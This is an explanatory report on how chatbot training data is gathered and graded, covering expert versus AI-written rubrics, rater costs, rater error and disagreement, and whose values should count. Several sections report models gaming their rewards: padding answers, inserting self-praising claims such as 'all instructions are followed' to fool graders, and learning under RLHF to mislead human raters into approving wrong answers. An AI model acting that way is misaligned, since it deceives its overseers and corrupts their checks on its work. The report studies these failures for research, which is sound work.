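Mercor's paper *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that training on 874 expert-written tasks nearly doubled an open model's first-attempt success rate on a test of professional work, and tripled the rate in corporate law. The overall rate started at 3.8%, so on the 480 test tasks the model went from about 18 successes to at most 36. None of the training tasks appeared in the test, but Mercor's experts wrote both. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on tasks written by generalists or AI. It shows that a small amount of this data can help, but not that experts had to write it.

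### Can AI write the rubrics?

Other comparisons are less favorable to AI-written rubrics than Gunjal and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which AI judges were on average 27% more accurate with human-written rubrics than with AI-written ones. In another study they cite, GPT-4o's accuracy on a judging test fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9% with carelessly generated rubrics.

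AI-written rubrics tend to miss the detail that comes from experience. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that AI-written medical rubrics capture the general intent of human ones but not their specific clinical criteria. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated automatic rubrics for computer tasks only 0.2 to 0.4 points below expert-designed ones on a five-point scale. The gap came mainly from unusual cases, such as a website that suddenly asks users to prove they are human.

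The automatic methods keep improving. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then add and remove criteria. The scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. Expert rubrics are still the standard for judging these methods, but a developer may need them only for a sample of prompts and for the hard cases.

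### What expert judgment costs

User feedback is almost free, so the expense of hiring experts has to be justified. At an illustrative $95 an hour, an expert who spends half an hour comparing two answers costs $47.50. A rubric that takes an hour to write costs $95. If an AI grader applies that rubric to 10,000 answers, the expert's time costs about one cent per answer, excluding computing costs.

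That calculation overstates the advantage of rubrics. A rubric usually fits only one prompt, and a chatbot that writes 16 answers to it on each of, say, five passes through the data produces 80 answers, at a cost of about $1.19 each. Comparisons are also reusable, because the reward model trained on them works on new prompts. It makes more sense to ask what a fixed budget buys. For $475,000, a developer could get 10,000 of these comparisons or 5,000 rubrics, and none of the experiments above tests which would produce the better chatbot.

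A comparison may also take far less than half an hour. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers judged AI-written legal work. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, while scoring one answer against an existing rubric took 4.7. At $125 an hour, the paper's assumed rate for lawyers recruited through a data firm, a comparison costs about $4 and a rubric score about $10. At $1,000 an hour, its assumed rate for lawyers at large firms, they cost about $32 and $79.

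A rubric costs very little per prompt when it serves many prompts. At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into a single rubric with four criteria, which an AI grader applied throughout a training run with 79,000 examples. Search results improved by up to 6.7% compared with pass-or-fail rewards, although the new reward also included an automatic measure of search quality. The cost of experts therefore doesn't rule them out, but it is a reason to use them where users can't judge the answer themselves.

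### How rubrics fail

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. In the drug example, the plain answer would still score 8 out of 10 if it also told the patient to stop taking an essential medicine.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, found that training can make this much worse. They trained a small model on automatically generated medical rubrics, using a strong AI grader. When three leading models judged the answers with the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

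About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. The same is true of 76% of the weight in HealthBench's criteria, which clinicians wrote. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than to list all the ways an answer could go wrong.

Experts may also recognize quality that they can't put into a list. Yang and colleagues had an AI write legal answers at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers compared two answers directly, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores ranked the pair correctly only 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. However, the better answers were usually longer, and a follow-up test linked about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance to length. Without that part, they would have chosen correctly about 56% of the time. Length can be a sign of thorough legal work, but lawyers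 may share some of the crowd's bias toward long answers. Developers could also combine the two methods. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges that compared exam answers using a rubric did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

Grader errors matter more in training than in testing. A mistaken grade only adds noise to a test, but in training it gives the model an incentive to repeat the error, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the problem on criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these credits that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was accepting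 an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their grader, so their gains may be somewhat inflated.

Yu and colleagues reduce such errors by using fixed rules wherever possible. In the drug example, an AI could extract the dose from the answer without seeing the correct dose, and a program could then compare the two.

Some models learn to add praise for their own answers. In Meta's AdvancedIF experiments, the chatbot began to include remarks like "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. He et al. stopped this by training a better grader and adding a criterion against such remarks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly contained claims to satisfy the rubric, even when the requested explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight of the model's answers got full marks on 41% of prompts,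 so the rubric no longer helped to tell those answers apart.

Developers can look for this kind of reward hacking by grading the answers a second time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger model from a different family, and checks whether the two scores diverge. But if both graders use the same rubric, the comparison won't reveal criteria that the expert forgot. To find those, someone has to judge the answers without the rubric.

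## Rater errors, disagreement and whose values count

Raters who judge answers without a rubric are open to three objections. They can be wrong. Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, because they want different things from a chatbot. And on some questions, even a careful, well-informed rater may have no right to decide for everyone else. Hiring better-qualified raters mainly helps with the first problem.

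### Raters who approve wrong answers

The best-known experiment on rater error is now mostly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models and had people check the models' answers before and after training. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

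The researchers tried two rewards for the story task. One came from evaluators who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other came from LMArena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Reward during training | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
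|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' judgments (story) | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| LMArena votes (story) | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely got better at either task, but people approved their answers more often. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than chance. The raters were making an effort, since the freelancers used their full three minutes and the students wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote, and they were harder to read.

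In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and it never gave the reward model the story. The chatbot usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so training could reward little besides persuasive arguments. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer chatbot model and had it reason before answering, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

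The critics reran only the version that used LMArena votes, and did so without the human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the story out deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but the paper had presented its setup as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the missing text. The programming result holds up better. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

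Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF can raise both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false became more common on a test called Marketplace. Raters and the reward model both need the material that shows whether an answer is right, because even a well-qualified rater would have been guessing without the story.

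### When the model outperforms the expert

More time and better materials may not be enough if the model is more accurate than the rater. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses a case step by step by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without references were right on 22% of the hard cases.

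If one of the physicians with references graded the system and marked every diagnosis that differed from their own as wrong, training on those grades would make the system worse. In 100 hard cases, the system would be right 83 times and the physician 36 times. Even if the system also got those 36 cases right, the physician would reject its other 47 correct diagnoses.

The physicians were generalists, and Park notes the objection that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult. The study therefore doesn't show that the system beats the best available expert. But a developer who hires physicians to grade answers will often get generalists, and their verdicts on these cases would be a poor reward signal.

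The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A doctor who wouldn't have thought of a rare disease may still know which blood test would confirm it, and anyone can run a program or open a citation. Raters should therefore be better at grading answers than their success rate at producing them suggests. The Microsoft figures don't measure how well physicians judge someone else's diagnosis.

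This reply is often right, but it depends on having a check that a wrong answer would fail. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs because their few simple tests missed the bugs. Omissions are also hard to catch. A doctor can look up every drug on a list, but has to work out much of the treatment to notice that one is missing. And raters have no quick way to test some advice, such as whether to change careers.

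When the true outcome is known, a developer can reward the model for matching it instead of asking a weaker expert to approve the answer. Experts are then more useful for supplying cases with confirmed outcomes or designing the checks.

### Disagreement that isn't error

People with relevant skills often disagree about the same answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, different students' verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of only 0.63, even though each program was either correct or incorrect. In the legal experiment described earlier, lawyers chose the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Two lawyers with that accuracy, judging independently, would agree on about 56% of pairs of answers if all pairs were equally hard, and on more if some were easier.

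Developers often treat disagreement among raters as a sign of poor work and filter it out. That makes sense when there is a right answer, but when people simply have different preferences, it removes the minority's views. For example, a simplified version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 filter keeps the three verdicts out of five that agree most. If each rater chooses either answer A or answer B, and 30% of people prefer A, the three kept verdicts are always unanimous. They favor A only when at least three of the five raters do, which happens about 16% of the time. The minority's share of the data therefore falls from 30% to 16%, and the gap between the scores a reward model learns for the two answers nearly doubles, from ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 to ln(0.837/0.163) ≈ 1.6.

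Screening people can be even harsher. Suppose a rater agrees with the developer's staff on every clear question but disagrees on the 30% that are contested, because their values differ. That rater would score 70% for agreement, below the soft cutoff of 75% that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Someone who judges 40% of the questions properly and tosses a coin for the rest would also score about 70%, so the score can't be used to tell careful raters with different values from careless ones.

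Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suggest giving raters some of the same questions twice. A thoughtful dissenter will mostly repeat the earlier verdict, while the coin-tosser often won't. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the questions carefully and guesses the rest, so the two methods give these rates:

Agreement with an expert = (1 + cη)/2

Agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

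Here c measures how clear the choices are and how far the expert's preferences match the population's, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater gives a different verdict when judging the same question again. Suppose most choices are close, so that c = 0.2, and δ = 0.1. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the questions does so 58% of the time, a difference that is very hard to detect. When they judge the same questions twice, the careful rater repeats their own verdict 95% of the time and the one who sometimes guesses does so 86% of the time. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 verdicts per rater to judge carefulness reasonably well, even under optimistic assumptions.

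The method can miss careless raters because its model is based on the assumption that they guess at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it would answer repeated questions with perfect consistency. It therefore seems best to combine repeated questions with a few where the right answer is beyond dispute.

### Leaving the definitions to raters

In 2022, Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom than OpenAI did. For most purposes, its researchers "let our crowdworkers interpret" helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", as Coyne (2026) recounts in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Anthropic selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, not for agreeing with its staff, and banned only a few for very poor work. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as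 a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report 63% agreement for Anthropic's data, compared with about 73% among InstructGPT's screened labelers. Lower agreement was to be expected, since Anthropic had left the definitions open. It also means nobody can say exactly what standard the data reflects.

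Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles for judging answers conflict, using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favored, if either. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers, so even a rater who followed them faithfully would have had to choose between them. In many other pairs, no principle favored either answer.

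When the principles did agree on an answer, the human raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call this "arbitrary", which seems too strong, because the raters had never received these principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them. In the Anthropic cases where they chose one answer over the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's reading of the principles 9% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 did so 16% of the time. Some of the disagreement they call arbitrary is therefore probably a difference in interpretation.

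When principles conflicted, the raters tended to put rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty above being helpful or protecting free speech, though no principle always won. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data learned a similar order of priorities, with 14–21% of the pairs of principles reversed. The chatbots trained with those reward models had 44–71% of the pairs reversed, and were no closer to the raters than before training. Buyl and colleagues measured this by asking the chatbots which answer they preferred, so the answers the chatbots write might match the raters' priorities better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that careful rating alone determines how a chatbot handles conflicts between values.

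### Who should decide?

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment, giving the verdicts the designers would have given with more time. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, as members of a representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to accept.

The raters' role matters most when the developer disagrees with them. If they are extending the developer's judgment, the developer can overrule them. If they are supplying evidence, the developer has a reason to reconsider. If they have authority, the developer should normally accept their decision even if it thinks they are mistaken. InstructGPT's labelers had the first role, since OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. Coyne places Anthropic's crowdworkers in the second role,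 supplying evidence.

He applies the distinction to four kinds of question:

| Question | Raters' role | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Is this drug dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with medical knowledge |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgment, perhaps with evidence about customers | People who understand what the designers want |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about community standards | A representative sample of the community |
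| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A representative group with a binding say |

A pharmacist's judgment about a drug's dose should outweigh the judgments of any number of people who don't know the drug, and making the panel more representative wouldn't help. Representation matters more for offensive language, because a linguist can explain a word's history, but whether people find it offensive depends on who they are. Coyne adds that a diverse panel may spot harm better than a proportional one, because members of a small group may notice harms that outsiders miss.

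Coyne gives the company the main say on tone because it owns the product and its reputation is at stake. User reactions are also reasonable evidence about tone, as Meta's experiment with hearts suggested.

The election case raises two questions. Who won is a fact, and a representative panel's vote cannot make a false answer true. But the public has a claim to be heard on whether the chatbot should answer or stay out of the argument. Coyne's main recommendation is to separate ratings on the two kinds of question and use a different process for each. Someone must then decide how much each rating counts in the final reward, and he acknowledges that this raises the same question of who should decide.

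Even when a panel of raters is perfectly representative, training can leave the minority's views out of the chatbot's answers, because strong optimization enlarges a majority's lead, as in the Great Wall example. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, predicts each rater's verdict separately and lets the developer choose which groups should count and in what proportions. The method doesn't settle whose views should count, but it makes the developer state its choice.

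### Users, guidelines and public input

Supporters of user feedback can argue that chatbots serve their users, not raters hired in other countries. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's raters were a representative sample of the world's chatbot users. According to Lodoen and Orchard, about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were largely white.

But the users who click aren't a representative sample either. Hearts are rare in Meta's chatbot, and a person who leaves one every day counts far more than someone who never does. Arena's votes also come only from people who choose to visit the site. Users have a strong claim to decide how a chatbot talks to them, but a developer can respect that with a personal setting, without training everyone's chatbot on their clicks. Paying raters may make representation easier, because a developer can recruit people from groups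 that rarely click. It would have to select them to represent those groups, not because they agree with its staff.

Another reply is that a company can publish its written guideline, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. Critics can then object to a particular sentence, which is hard to do with a reward model trained on a million clicks. That helps, but Buyl and colleagues' results suggest that the text alone reveals too little about how raters settle difficult cases. The researchers want developers to record those decisions and the reasons for them. Publishing examples would let outsiders see, say, how often raters put avoiding offense ahead of free speech, though outsiders would still need some way to change the guideline.

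The public can decide questions of value without rating thousands of answers or knowing anything about drug doses. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 project that Coyne describes, an outside group chosen to represent the public writes principles, and an AI model applies them to answers.

The group has less control than it seems to if it writes only the principles, because whoever applies them has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. AI models may not decide as people would. Buyl and colleagues tested 21 sometimes conflicting principles, which were this project's starting statements. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked more than a third of the pairs of principles in the opposite order to the human raters. A developer could reduce this problem by also asking the group to judge a set of hard cases and testing the AI grader against those judgments.

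Coyne also warns that companies may claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control. The raters then seem partly to blame for a harmful answer, although the company chose them, wrote their instructions and could overrule them.
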